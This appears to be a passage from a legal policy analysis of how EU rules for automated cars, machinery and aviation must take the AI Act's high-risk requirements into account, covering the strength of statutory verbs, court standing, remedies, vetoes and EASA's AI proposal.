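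The committee consulted the local Māori tribes, recorded their concerns and granted permission. The Supreme Court held this was not enough. The committee should have shown that it understood the tribes' interests in the area, including their spiritual interests and their role as guardians of the sea, and then explained, at least briefly, why other factors outweighed those interests. The court also said it would not read a statute as limiting respect for Treaty principles unless Parliament had made that intention quite clear.

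The committee could still have approved the mine after proper consideration, so "take into account" did not become "give effect to". But the court required much more than ITLOS did under nearly the same words, and much of the difference came from the Treaty. According to the advisers' report in the Crown Law bundle, *Trans-Tasman* supports reading all legislation consistently with the Treaty. Officials also cite it for the point that Treaty principles can be a mandatory consideration even where a statute does not mention them.

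Courts are unlikely to give the AI Act's requirements that kind of constitutional standing, but the ruling's account of proper consideration could be applied to them more easily. If a judge applied it to the Commission's rules for automated cars, the Commission would have to show that it understood the purpose of lifetime logs and explain why something else mattered more.

### A government chooses the weaker verb

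In their 2023 coalition deal, the National Party and New Zealand First agreed to review references to the Treaty principles in legislation. On 23 February 2026 Cabinet decided that, in the Acts under review, a duty regarding the Treaty should be no stronger than to "take into account". The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* explains that this phrase would replace stronger standards such as "give effect". The review covers 19 Acts, and the limit affects ten of them, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal says education Treaty overhaul may be worse than Treaty Principles Bill* (2026).

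New Zealand's Justice Minister, Paul Goldsmith, told Cabinet that duties to "give effect" to the Treaty principles did not promote "the balanced consideration of all relevant factors". He chose "take into account" instead because it allows decision-makers to weigh the Treaty against other things. His choice shows the wording a government tends to use when it wants to preserve discretion, though it isn't direct evidence of what EU legislators meant.

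The advisers wanted fewer variations, not a ceiling. They suggested "have regard to" or "take account of" for bodies outside the Crown or for decisions with competing considerations. They suggested stronger wording, such as "give effect to", where the duty falls on the Crown or is meant to be absolute. Goldsmith added the ceiling late, and a quality panel at his ministry said the analysis was not good enough for ministers to make informed decisions.

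The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, examined the plan in *Te Tinihanga o ngā Mātāpono* (2026). It found that Cabinet had breached the principles of good government and active protection, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Waitangi Tribunal report flags violations of Treaty/Tiriti principles*. An earlier critic, quoted in 1News' *'Damaging effect': Proposed changes to Treaty clauses revealed* (2026), said the wording would put "a very low ceiling" on the weight decision-makers could give the Treaty.

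Goldsmith replied that he did not accept that the legislation "weakens treaty obligations" (1News, *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his own Cabinet paper, which called "give effect" the stronger standard and objected that it left too little room for balancing. If the change did not alter anyone's obligations, it would not create the balance he wanted.

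His officials gave him some support, writing that where Māori have a significant interest, the particular wording "may make little practical difference" to how a court interprets the duty. *Trans-Tasman* is a good example. However, the officials rated their evidence on the effects as weak, because they had not consulted Māori or the agencies that would apply the new wording.

The ceiling may not last even if Parliament adopts it. In September 2026, *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* (Tukaki, 2026) reported three new bills targeting Treaty references. The opposition Labour Party has promised to scrap the reforms (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review*, 2026). In November, the governing coalition fell short of a majority in the final election count and would need a centrist party's support to stay in power (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls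 short of majority in election final count*, 2026).

### England strengthens a duty

England recently moved in the other direction. Public bodies used to have to "have regard to" the purposes of national parks, such as conserving natural beauty and wildlife, when they made decisions affecting the parks. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 replaced this with a duty to "seek to further" those purposes, and also strengthened the duty for other protected landscapes. Wales kept the old wording for its national parks, according to HCR Law's *Development in National Parks*.

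Mr Justice Mould gave the first substantive ruling on the new duty in *New Forest National Park Authority v Secretary of State* (2025). Simon Lillington wanted to add a first-floor extension to the back of a property in Linwood. The park authority refused permission, but a planning inspector allowed his appeal. The authority argued that the inspector had not fulfilled the new duty.

The judge said the change of verb created a "strengthened duty", according to the Campaign for National Parks' *7 things we learnt from the High Court about National Parks*. But he found no error in the inspector's decision, as Local Government Lawyer's *National park authority fails in Planning Court challenge* reports, and the permission stood. Nobody had disputed that the stronger duty applied, only whether the inspector had met it.

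In a case about 165 new homes in Cranbrook, Kent, everyone involved, including the developers and the government, agreed that the law had become stricter. But the High Court held that the duty does not require an authority to refuse permission whenever some harm to the landscape remains, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court considers duty to “seek to further”*. The summary in LexisNexis' *England* (2025) calls the duty "strengthened but qualified". An authority may still approve a harmful scheme for its benefits, with reasons and measures to reduce the harm.

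Under a more pointed provision of national park law, authorities must attach "greater weight" to conservation when it conflicts with a park's other purpose, promoting public enjoyment. Even then, conservation does not automatically prevail, according to a summary of a Lake District ruling in LexisNexis' *England and Wales* (2025).

The new verb may have mattered more in a case that never reached a contested judgment. The government had decided that a car park extension in the Dedham Vale, a protected landscape in eastern England, did not need an environmental impact assessment. The minister then consented to judgment against the government, according to Landmark Chambers' *Secretary of State concedes early legal challenge on new protected landscapes duty*. Campaigners for strong duties can cite this concession, but it is limited evidence because the minister's lawyers may have seen other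 weaknesses in the decision.

The difference between the two verbs should be clearest where a body could avoid harm cheaply. Suppose a council approves a barn in a national park, and a darker roof would make it much less visible at no extra cost. Under the old duty, the council could note this and do nothing. A council that must seek to further the park's natural beauty would struggle to explain why it did not ask for the darker roof.

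The EU formula does not go that far. A duty to seek to further the purposes of Article 12 would require the Commission to look for an affordable way to record near misses, such as keeping only the time, speed and type of fault and deleting the video. It is less clear that "taken into account" requires the Commission to look for a compromise once it has properly considered and rejected full logging.

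### A ladder of verbs

The rulings can be arranged only roughly by how much freedom each expression leaves, because the cases come from different legal systems and no court has compared all the expressions.

| Expression, from weakest to strongest | What the body must do | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| "Take into account", "have regard to" | Consider the text or aim properly, then decide | ITLOS on Article 207; *Hotak* on "due regard" |
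| "Take utmost account" | Follow the text unless it does not suit the circumstances, and give reasons | *KPN*, on telecoms regulators |
| "Seek to further" | Make an active effort towards an aim, which other interests may still outweigh | The *New Forest* and Cranbrook rulings |
| "Base on" | Build the measure on the text, though not on every element of it | WTO Appellate Body |
| "Give effect to" | Implement the text | *King Salmon* |
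| "At least have the same effect as" | Treat the text as a minimum | ITLOS on Article 211 |
| "Conform to" | Match every element of the text | WTO Appellate Body |

The ranking of verbs is least certain in the middle. Parliament used "seek to further" for an aim, such as natural beauty, whereas "base on" in the beef case referred to a written standard. A duty to further a broad aim may require more than a duty to base a rule on a text in some cases, and less in others.

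The EU's general formula for AI belongs on the lowest rung. It uses the same verb as Article 207, without "utmost" or any minimum level of protection. If the Court of Justice held that the *Friesland Coberco* duty to give reasons also binds the Commission, the formula would move closer to the second rung.

The machinery clause is much stricter, probably between "base on" and "give effect to". The Commission would have less freedom to choose among the relevant AI requirements than a WTO member has to choose among the elements of a standard. But requiring a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act is less strict than setting a minimum, as Article 211 does for ships.

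So if the Commission left event logs out of its rules for both cars and factory robots, a court should treat the two omissions differently. For robots, it would ask whether the rules contain something that serves the same purpose as Article 12. For cars, it would first ask how the Commission had considered the article, and might never ask what the rules achieve.

### When the context outweighs the verb

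In some of these cases, the courts found a stronger duty than the statute's wording suggests, so relying on the verb alone would give the wrong answer. In *Munjaz*, the statute contained no express duty to have regard to the code on seclusion, yet the House of Lords demanded cogent reasons for departing from it. In *Harris*, the High Court read "have regard to" as leaving the Environment Agency very little freedom over protected fens.

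Legislators do not always choose verbs with care. New Zealand's advisers found an "apparent randomness" in the Treaty clauses, and it would be unwise to infer much from the difference between "honour" and "uphold" if nobody thought about it at the time. The EU clauses look more deliberate, because legislators repeated one formula and used clearly different wording only for machinery. A court therefore has better grounds for giving weight to the verb in the EU clauses than in the New Zealand ones.

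The reason for a contrast in wording also matters. ITLOS took the contrast between Articles 207 and 211 at face value, whereas the judge in *Harris* gave little weight to a similar contrast because he thought it reflected a division of labour between public bodies.

The verb may matter less than how specific the text is, as the court pointed out in *King Salmon*. Even under the machinery clause, the Commission could say that it had reflected Article 15 whether it required a factory robot's detector to notice 99 percent of hands in its path or only 97 percent. A judge could much more easily check whether it had reflected a rule on logging. A firm verb therefore protects the factory worker more on logging than on the detector's accuracy, although a missed hand is the more immediate danger.

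## Who could sue over weak AI rules, and what would they win?

A court can rule on what "taken into account" means only if somebody brings a case. Very few people can challenge the Commission's technical rules directly, and the governments that can do so most easily may have voted for those rules. For example, three cities persuaded one EU court that the Commission had unlawfully weakened a pollution limit for diesel cars, but they lost on appeal because they had no right to sue.

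### Who may go to the EU courts

Standing is the right to bring a particular legal challenge. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2012) gives it automatically to the member states, the European Parliament and the Council. Any of them can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission act without showing that the act affects them.

Companies, associations and individuals must normally also show that the act is of both "direct" and "individual" concern to them, unless the Commission addressed it to them. Since 1963, the Court of Justice has read individual concern very narrowly, requiring the act to affect the claimant in a way that sets them apart from everybody else. Someone who crosses roads every day cannot meet that test, because almost everyone crosses roads.

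The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, opened an easier route, as Bergström's *Defending restricted standing for individuals to bring direct actions against legislative measures* explains. A claimant does not have to show individual concern to challenge a "regulatory act" that needs no implementing measures. Delegated and implementing acts of general application count as regulatory acts, so this route covers the kind of rules the Commission would write for automated cars. But the claimant must still show direct concern, which means the act itself changes their legal position.

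Suppose the Commission's rules for automated cars require no lifetime logs. A pedestrian may be in more danger and a company that sells logging equipment loses business, but the legal rights of both stay the same. A carmaker has a better claim to direct concern, because the rules determine what it must build, but few carmakers would sue to get more obligations. National authorities also have to approve each type of car under the rules. If a court treated those approvals as implementing measures, direct concern would no longer be enough, and the claimant would also have to show individual concern.

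Everyone, including governments, has only two months from publication to bring the case, and a flaw in AI rules may take much longer to show up on the road.

### The diesel limits

The EU's Euro 6 standard allows a diesel car to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For years manufacturers had to meet such limits only in a laboratory, and many cars emitted far more on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its cars contained software that gave false test results. The Commission was already preparing tests in real traffic with portable equipment, and had to decide what counted as a pass.

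It multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". The Commission justified the factors by citing statistical and technical uncertainties in the measurements. According to Wired-Gov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update*, the draft also cited technical limits on how quickly manufacturers could improve the diesel cars they were already making. Out-Law News' *European Parliament adopts emission testing rules and rejects bid to veto plan* gives the first two factors and their starting dates, and DieselNet's *EU* and ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) give the later reductions. Multiplying each factor by the limit of 80 gives the permitted emissions.

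| Factor | When it was to apply, or when the Commission adopted it | Permitted on the road (mg/km) | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | New models from September 2017 | 168 | 110% |
| 1.5 | New models from January 2020, as first planned | 120 | 50% |
| 1.43 | Replaced 1.5 in 2018 | 114.4 | 43% |
| 1.10 | Adopted in 2022 | 88 | 10% |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid had restricted traffic to reduce air pollution. They sued the Commission in 2016, arguing that it could not set limits weaker than those in the Euro 6 regulation.

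The cities won in December 2018, as the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) reports. The judges held that the 80-milligram limit was an essential element of the regulation, so only legislators could change it. The regulation also required cars to meet the limit in real driving. The Commission could design the tests, but it could not change the limit cars had to meet in them. Even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car complied with Euro 6.

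On standing, the General Court relied on a directive that forbade member states to "prohibit, restrict or impede" the registration, sale or "circulation on the road" of cars that met EU requirements. If Paris banned diesel cars that emitted more than 80 milligrams in traffic, it would ban cars that had passed the EU's road test. The court thought the directive ruled this out, so the Commission's factors directly limited what the cities could lawfully do.

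Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. An advocate general sided with the cities in 2021, according to Courthouse News, but the Court of Justice disagreed. In January 2022 it held that the directive concerned access to the car market, not the later use of cars, according to the court's summary, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). The words "circulation on the road" were there to stop states from indirectly keeping approved cars off the market. The cities could still restrict polluting cars locally, so the factors had not reduced their powers and the cities were not directly concerned.

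Because the cities had more power over traffic than they had feared, the Court of Justice dismissed their actions as inadmissible, without deciding whether the Commission had been entitled to raise the limits. No government could take over the challenge, since the two-month deadline for suing had passed in 2016.

A city that wanted lifetime logs in automated cars would face the same obstacle, and its argument would be weaker. Euro 6 set a numerical limit that the Commission had to respect, whereas the clause for automated vehicles only obliges the Commission to take Article 12 into account. A court that rejected a factor of 2.1 might still accept a reasoned decision to require fewer logs.

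### An injured pedestrian in a national court

Someone who cannot sue in the EU courts may be able to raise the same point in a national court. If a case there depends on whether an EU act is valid, the national court can ask the Court of Justice, and must do so before treating the act as invalid. People who had no clear right to sue directly can normally do this even after the two-month limit for direct actions has passed.

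But the validity of the Commission's rules has to matter to the national case. Suppose an automated car fails to detect a pedestrian and breaks her leg, and she sues the manufacturer. She argues that the Commission never considered Article 12, so its rules are invalid. Even if she is right, the manufacturer had no duty to keep lifetime logs, since Article 12 does not bind carmakers. The judge could decide her claim under ordinary liability law without asking whether the rules are valid. She may also struggle to prove that the car had failed to detect people before, because nobody kept a record.

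She would do better to challenge the national authority's approval of that type of car. The authority applied the Commission's rules when it approved the car, so their validity would matter to her case. However, national law decides who may bring such a case, and in some countries claimants must show that the approval infringed a right of their own. Before the accident, she would probably have been just one of many people who might encounter such a car. She would also have to pay for the case, the Court of Justice's answer alone could take more than a year, and winning would not compensate her for her leg.

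Environmental groups have a stronger position in national courts because of another diesel case. Recirculating exhaust gas lowers nitrogen oxide emissions, but Germany's motor transport authority had approved Volkswagen software that reduced recirculation in cold weather. Recirculation worked fully only above 15°C and stopped below minus 9°C. At 10.4°C, Germany's average temperature in 2018, the rate was 85 percent. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, challenged the approval in Schleswig-Holstein, and the German government argued that the group had no standing.

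The Court of Justice ruled for the association in November 2022, ten months after the cities had lost. According to the court's *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022), member states must give such associations some way to challenge a vehicle approval that may breach the ban on "defeat devices". This duty comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters, read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges added that protecting the engine cannot justify software that runs for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

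In *The Court of Justice confirms environmental NGOs can challenge all violations*, Dabrowska expected the ruling to have the most effect in Central and Eastern Europe, where groups could often challenge only certain permits and planning decisions. She also found that the ruling exposed a "puzzling distinction of rights" in the Court's case law.

AI safety groups seem to have no equivalent right to sue. Nakanishi's *Introductory Note to Case C-873/19* identifies Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention as the basis of the ruling, and that article applies to environmental law. A group might use it against an AI system that controls a car's exhaust, but probably not against one that detects pedestrians. Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer bodies bring collective actions, but only against companies that infringe the Act, and a carmaker does not infringe Article 12 by building a car without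 logs.

Even with standing, an AI safety group would have a harder task than Deutsche Umwelthilfe had. Deutsche Umwelthilfe argued that the approval broke a rule, but an approval for a car without lifetime logs would follow the Commission's rules exactly, so the group would first have to get those rules overturned. Its best chance may be to persuade a government to sue within the two-month deadline. It could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but cannot annul the rules.

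### Rules that never come

All of these challenges require an act to contest. The clause for automated vehicles sets no date for new rules, so even a member state would have nothing to contest if the Commission left the existing rules unchanged.

The position is different when legislators set a deadline. The EU's 2012 regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, restricts substances that disrupt the hormone system. It gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission published draft criteria, which critics attacked as unscientific and bad for trade, and then let the deadline pass while it prepared an impact assessment.

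Sweden raised its concerns in October 2013 and did not get a reply until February 2014, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council's lawyers. Sweden made a formal request, was told only that work was continuing, and sued in July 2014. Four other member states, the Parliament and the Council joined the case on Sweden's side.

The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden in December 2015, a month after the hearing. *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015) held that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to act by the deadline. Criticism of the draft did not remove that obligation. The impact assessment did not remove it either, because the regulation did not require one or extend the deadline for it. The Commission also could not rely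 on the smooth working of the market, since legislators had already balanced trade against health in the regulation.

That last point would help someone challenge weak AI rules as well as missing ones. The Council's lawyers noted that the Commission must also respect the legislators' limits when it adopts implementing acts. For automated cars, though, the legislators' balance is much harder to identify, because they told the Commission to consider the AI requirements without saying how much of them to keep.

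The situation for machinery closely resembles Sweden's case. A member state could sue if the Commission missed the August 2028 deadline for its delegated acts. Individuals could not sue, because the treaty lets private claimants complain only that an institution failed to address an act to them, and these delegated acts are general rules.

Rules can come long after such a case is won. The judgment on biocides came two years after the deadline. In January 2016, Food Packaging Forum's *Sweden disappointed by reaction to EDC court ruling* reported that Sweden's environment minister and several campaign groups were unhappy with the Commission's response. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. If the machinery rules followed the same timetable, the judgment would come in August 2030 and the rules in the spring of 2032.

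### What a winner gets

If a challenge to existing rules succeeds, the Court must declare the act void under *Article 264* of the treaty, though it may let some of the act's effects stand. The institution must then take the measures needed to comply, as the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* explains. The judges do not write the missing rule, so a successful challenge to the rules for automated cars would lead to a new decision by the Commission but would not itself require lifetime logs.

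Removing weak rules can leave the person who challenged them worse off. If the Court struck out the only recording requirement for automated cars, manufacturers would not have to record anything until the Commission replaced it. In the diesel case, the General Court annulled only the emission limits and kept the rest of the road test. It also left the limits in force for up to 12 months after any appeal, partly to protect public health, since tests with no limit would have been useless. Paris had also asked for one euro in damages for harm to its image, but the judges found no proof of harm and thought the annulment would have been enough compensation anyway.

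After losing in the General Court, the European Commission proposed legislation on the conformity factors, which would have fixed the lack of power that the court had found. In February 2020, Parliament's transport committee voted 38 to 7 to keep factors of 2.1 and 1.43, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Transport in favour of maintaining vehicle emission conformity*. Even if the cities' victory had survived the appeal, legislators might still have approved much the same emissions.

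If the Commission lost a case about the logs because it had failed to examine Article 12, it could carry out the missing study and adopt the same rule again without legislators' help. The American road agency did this with truck drivers' hours, and British ministers did it with the Independent Living Fund.

Parliament tried to prevent such repetition in 2015 by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The section forbids a judge to grant a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The judge may make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest. Had the rule applied in *Bracking*, which predates it, the government could have argued that better briefing papers would not have saved the fund, and the second decision suggests that this was true.

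The rule saves time when the result is certain, but it especially weakens duties of process. A body that broke such a duty can nearly always say it would have made the same choice anyway, and a judge who tests that claim has to guess how a minister would have weighed facts the minister never saw. A ministry that forgot to consider near misses might keep its AI rule by pointing to papers in which it had refused to add any cost for manufacturers. A challenger would need evidence that the missing study could have changed somebody's mind, for example by revealing a cheap form of logging that no official had looked at.

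American judges can also send a defective rule back to the agency for a better explanation while leaving it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. The D.C. Circuit usually considers how serious the defect is, including how likely the agency is to be able to justify its choice, and how much disruption removing the rule would cause. For someone who wants more logging, this is better than losing the weak rule altogether. But such orders often set no deadline, so an agency that is content with its rule has little reason to hurry. The 12-month deadline in the diesel case was firmer, because the limits would have lapsed when it passed.

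A ruling can still be valuable if the rule returns unchanged, because the Commission would have had to put its reasons and figures on record, and a challenger could attack those in a second case. A carmaker might also install the logs voluntarily while the legal position is uncertain. But a government considering a two-year lawsuit may reasonably ask whether it could get more by voting against the rules in the first place.

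### The political check

The Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act because it thinks the Commission has required too little, even if the Commission has made no legal error. Under Article 290 of the treaty (European Union, 2016), the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is weighted by population.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives national governments the main role in checking implementing acts.

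| | Delegated acts | Implementing acts |
|---|---|---|
| What the Parliament can do | Block the act for any reason | Tell the Commission that the draft exceeds its powers; the Commission must review the draft but may keep it |
| What governments can do | Block the act in the Council | Block the draft in a committee of national representatives |
| AI clauses that use this kind of act | Farm vehicles, motorcycles, general vehicle approval, machinery | Automated vehicles |
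| Clauses that use both | Railways, aviation | Railways, aviation |

The 2026 amendments did little to widen the Parliament's role in aviation, because five of the seven clauses they added concern implementing acts and two concern delegated acts.

The committee can reject a draft outright only by a qualified majority. If there is no such majority for or against the draft, the Commission can take it to an appeal committee, also made up of national representatives. If that committee cannot agree either, the Commission may adopt the draft. According to Parltrack, the appeal committee discussed 12 drafts on health and consumer policy in 2018 and reached no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11. A minority of governments that wanted lifetime logs could delay weak rules this way, but probably not stop them.

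The veto is rarely used and hard to win. The diesel factors went through an older procedure that gave the Parliament a right to oppose them. Its environment committee proposed a veto, calling the factors a "blanket derogation" from the legal limits, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)*. In February 2016 the full Parliament rejected the motion by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions. A veto needed a majority of all members, present or not, which was 376 of 751, so its supporters were 59 votes short.

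A veto also cannot improve a rule. Members who disliked the diesel factors had to choose between a lenient road test and a delay, at a time when cars on sale had no binding road limit. Similarly, if the Commission produced weak AI rules for machinery in the spring of 2028, the Parliament could block them, but robots might then have no AI requirements when the deadline passed. The 2026 regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union also allows the Commission's power over machinery to be revoked, but existing rules would stay in force and nobody could write better ones without new legislation.

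For automated cars, the Parliament's formal objection is only an opinion that the Commission has exceeded its powers. In 2018 the Parliament adopted nine such resolutions on implementing acts across all fields, and the Council adopted none. If the Commission adopted its draft anyway, the Parliament could sue within two months of the rules' publication, without having to show direct concern. It would then have to prove that the rules were unlawful, and showing that most of its members wanted lifetime logs would not help prove that.

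## What have standard-setters done with the AI Act's requirements so far?

The clauses in Articles 102 to 109 have applied only since 27 July 2026, but some bodies that write rules for these sectors started work earlier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts aviation rules for the Commission, published a detailed proposal on AI in November 2025. The Commission has a 2028 deadline for machinery, but trade unions complained in August 2026 that nobody knew what the new requirements would contain. The main EU rules on fully automated vehicles date from 2022, before the AI Act.

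### Aviation has a draft but no binding rules

Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists uses of AI in the presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, including a cockpit system that looks for other aircraft through cameras and warns the pilot.

EASA cannot itself adopt binding rules for such a system. It publishes a Notice of Proposed Amendment for comment, then sends an opinion to the Commission, which adopts a delegated or implementing act. EASA adds technical detail by its own decision.

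EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its AI project, sets the agency four tasks. EASA is to propose a general framework in response to the high-risk requirements, write means of compliance and guidance, adapt the rules in the fields that Article 108 names, and do the same in other fields such as aerodromes. The document lists 17 regulations or sets of rules to amend, including those on flight crews, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. EASA had therefore already planned to cover these four fields when legislators extended the duty to them in July 2026.

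The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, contains the general framework. EASA presents it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and expects it to "maintain the current level of safety". The consultation was open for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

The table compares the proposal with Articles 9 to 15. It draws on EASA's statements in a trade magazine article, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and on a drone website's summary, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

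| Article of the AI Act | What EASA proposes | Compared with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Rank each hazard on a five-step scale from no effect to deaths, estimate its likelihood, and set a matching level of assurance | Adapted to aviation's own scales |
| 10, data | Use data that represent the operating conditions, keep them traceable, and manage bias | Carried over |
| 11, documentation | Document compliance, including the risk assessment and the measures for human oversight | Carried over |
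| 12, record-keeping | Monitor performance in service and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations | Adapted, and possibly weakened |
| 13, transparency | Make sure operators understand the system's limits and can get an explanation of its outputs | Carried over, with more emphasis on explanation |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can intervene safely | Carried over for systems that assist or work with people; more automated systems left out for now |
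| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Verify performance and robustness, and allow no learning during operation | Robustness carried over, and stricter on learning; cybersecurity linked to aviation's information security rules, which EASA plans to amend |

No article is plainly missing, but comparing whole articles can hide gaps. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 16 separate requirements in Article 13, 12 in Article 14 and 8 in Article 15. EASA could have a full chapter on human oversight and still omit some of the 12 in Article 14.

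Article 12 is the most doubtful case. The drone website matches it with a duty to document compliance, but documents on how the designer tested the cockpit cameras would not record which aircraft the cameras missed in flight. EASA's own description is closer to Article 12. Organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that help investigators. They could hardly do this without data from actual flights, so the proposal seems to imply some logging. But if the final rules let each organisation decide what to record, they will be weaker than Article 12, which requires automatic logs.

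EASA has moved other requirements within its framework. Waller's presentation links the agency's ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act, and shows that EASA moved the risk of over-reliance on AI from ethics to human factors. Someone who compared only the ethics chapters would wrongly conclude that EASA had dropped it. EASA also goes beyond the Act's high-risk requirements in places. For systems that work closely with people, it wants to exclude any risk that the system creates attachment, encourages addictive behaviour or manipulates its user.

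### What the aviation proposal excludes

The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that cooperates with them under their supervision (Level 2). According to the drone website, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, and certain AI verification tools whose results no human checks independently. It also excludes systems with a high safety impact that combine machine learning with logical rules.

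EASA seems to intend these exclusions to keep the most dangerous AI systems from flying, not to let them fly without meeting any AI requirements, which would be a serious weakness. It told Halldale that it was "initially limiting the criticality level" of AI and preventing continuous learning in safety-related systems. If so, a company that wanted to let AI land a passenger jet would have no approved way to do it. That would protect passengers better than Article 15, which permits systems that keep learning as long as the developer controls the risk of feedback loops.

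EASA is already preparing guidance for some of the excluded systems. In June 2026, it published a new issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026) and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue covers more techniques and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The exclusion of Level 3 therefore looks temporary, and it may have little effect for now. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems, or of Level 3 systems that people can override, before 2035.

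The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. In the same article, it warned against rules that give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and called "black box" systems unsuitable for them. Its position would rule out some of Level 2. The criticism is reasonable on safety grounds, but it doesn't show that EASA has diluted the AI Act, because Article 14 requires effective human oversight without requiring a person to make every decision.

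### How much of it would bind anyone

The proposal consists of "detailed specifications", with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. A detailed specification is a technical text that EASA adopts itself, and it binds a company only if a binding rule or an approval refers to it. Acceptable means of compliance are even less binding. The maker of the cockpit cameras could follow them and expect EASA to accept the result, or it could propose another method.

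EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The duty to take the high-risk requirements into account will apply at that stage, because those regulations are the Commission's delegated and implementing acts. EASA's publication of specifications does not by itself fulfil or breach the Commission's duty.

EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. In September 2026, it listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The list included the first proposal, but no second proposal, opinion or final decision. EASA also wrote that the AI Act must be "applied coherently" with aviation's rules and certification processes, a point similar to one in recital 49. In the same week, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was "moving toward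 domain-specific requirements".

The Commission will probably not adopt binding rules until 2028. According to the dates in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), a project on aircraft noise and emissions took about 18 months from the public proposal to the first Commission act and 21 months to the second, and a project on air traffic systems took 22 months. If EASA published its second AI proposal at the end of 2026, the Commission would, at the same pace, adopt its rules between June and October 2028.

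The same plan gives reason to doubt that those rules will be detailed. EASA has made simplifying rules a new priority, and expects this to reduce the number of documents it issues, "in particular EASA Opinions", which propose binding rules. The Commission could, for example, adopt a short article requiring AI in aircraft to be trustworthy and leave the seven subjects in the table to EASA's specifications. EASA could then change the rule on records by its own decision, and neither the Parliament nor the Council could veto the change.

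This would matter less in aviation than in most sectors. Much of aircraft safety already depends on specifications that are not binding in themselves, which manufacturers follow because they cannot sell an aircraft without approval. The camera maker would have to satisfy EASA either way. But if EASA later relaxed the specification, a court would find it harder to say that the Commission had failed to consider Article 12, because the Commission would not have made that decision.

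EASA's file already contains strong evidence that it considered the AI Act's requirements, and nobody could plausibly say that it had overlooked the Act. The terms of reference name the high-risk requirements, and the project builds on a 283-page EASA concept paper and on research into training data and model robustness. A challenger might still find a factor that nobody studied, because the terms of reference provide only for a "light" impact assessment.

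### Cars, and rules written at the United Nations

The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, in August 2022, before legislators had passed the AI Act, so it could not have taken the Act's requirements into account. Amendments that the Commission adopted before 27 July 2026 also fell outside the duty. Only acts adopted after that date can show how the Commission understands the duty.

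Recital 27 of the July 2026 regulation says that the AI requirements have yet to be incorporated into the Section B laws, so the European Union evidently did not think the existing rules had settled the matter.

The 2022 rules nevertheless overlap with the AI Act. Manufacturers must manage safety systematically, test vehicles in many traffic scenarios and report safety problems after sale. The vehicle must also record certain events, similar to those listed in UN Regulation No 157 on automated lane keeping, which include emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures.

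Such a list captures more near misses than a crash recorder does, but not all of them. An automated shuttle that brakes hard for a shadow may well record an emergency manoeuvre, but one that fails to see a pedestrian who jumps clear need not record anything, because nothing on the list has happened. The Commission could fairly say that vehicle law already contains part of Article 12, but it lacks the part that would reveal missed pedestrians.

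UN rules create a further problem. A UN forum in Geneva adopted Regulation No 157 and has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The EU votes there on behalf of its member states, alongside countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom, which have no duty to consider the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposes the EU's position and the Council adopts it. The Council's decision is not an implementing act on automated vehicles, so the clause in the vehicle safety regulation does not cover it. Legislators could have closed this gap, as they did for ships' equipment.

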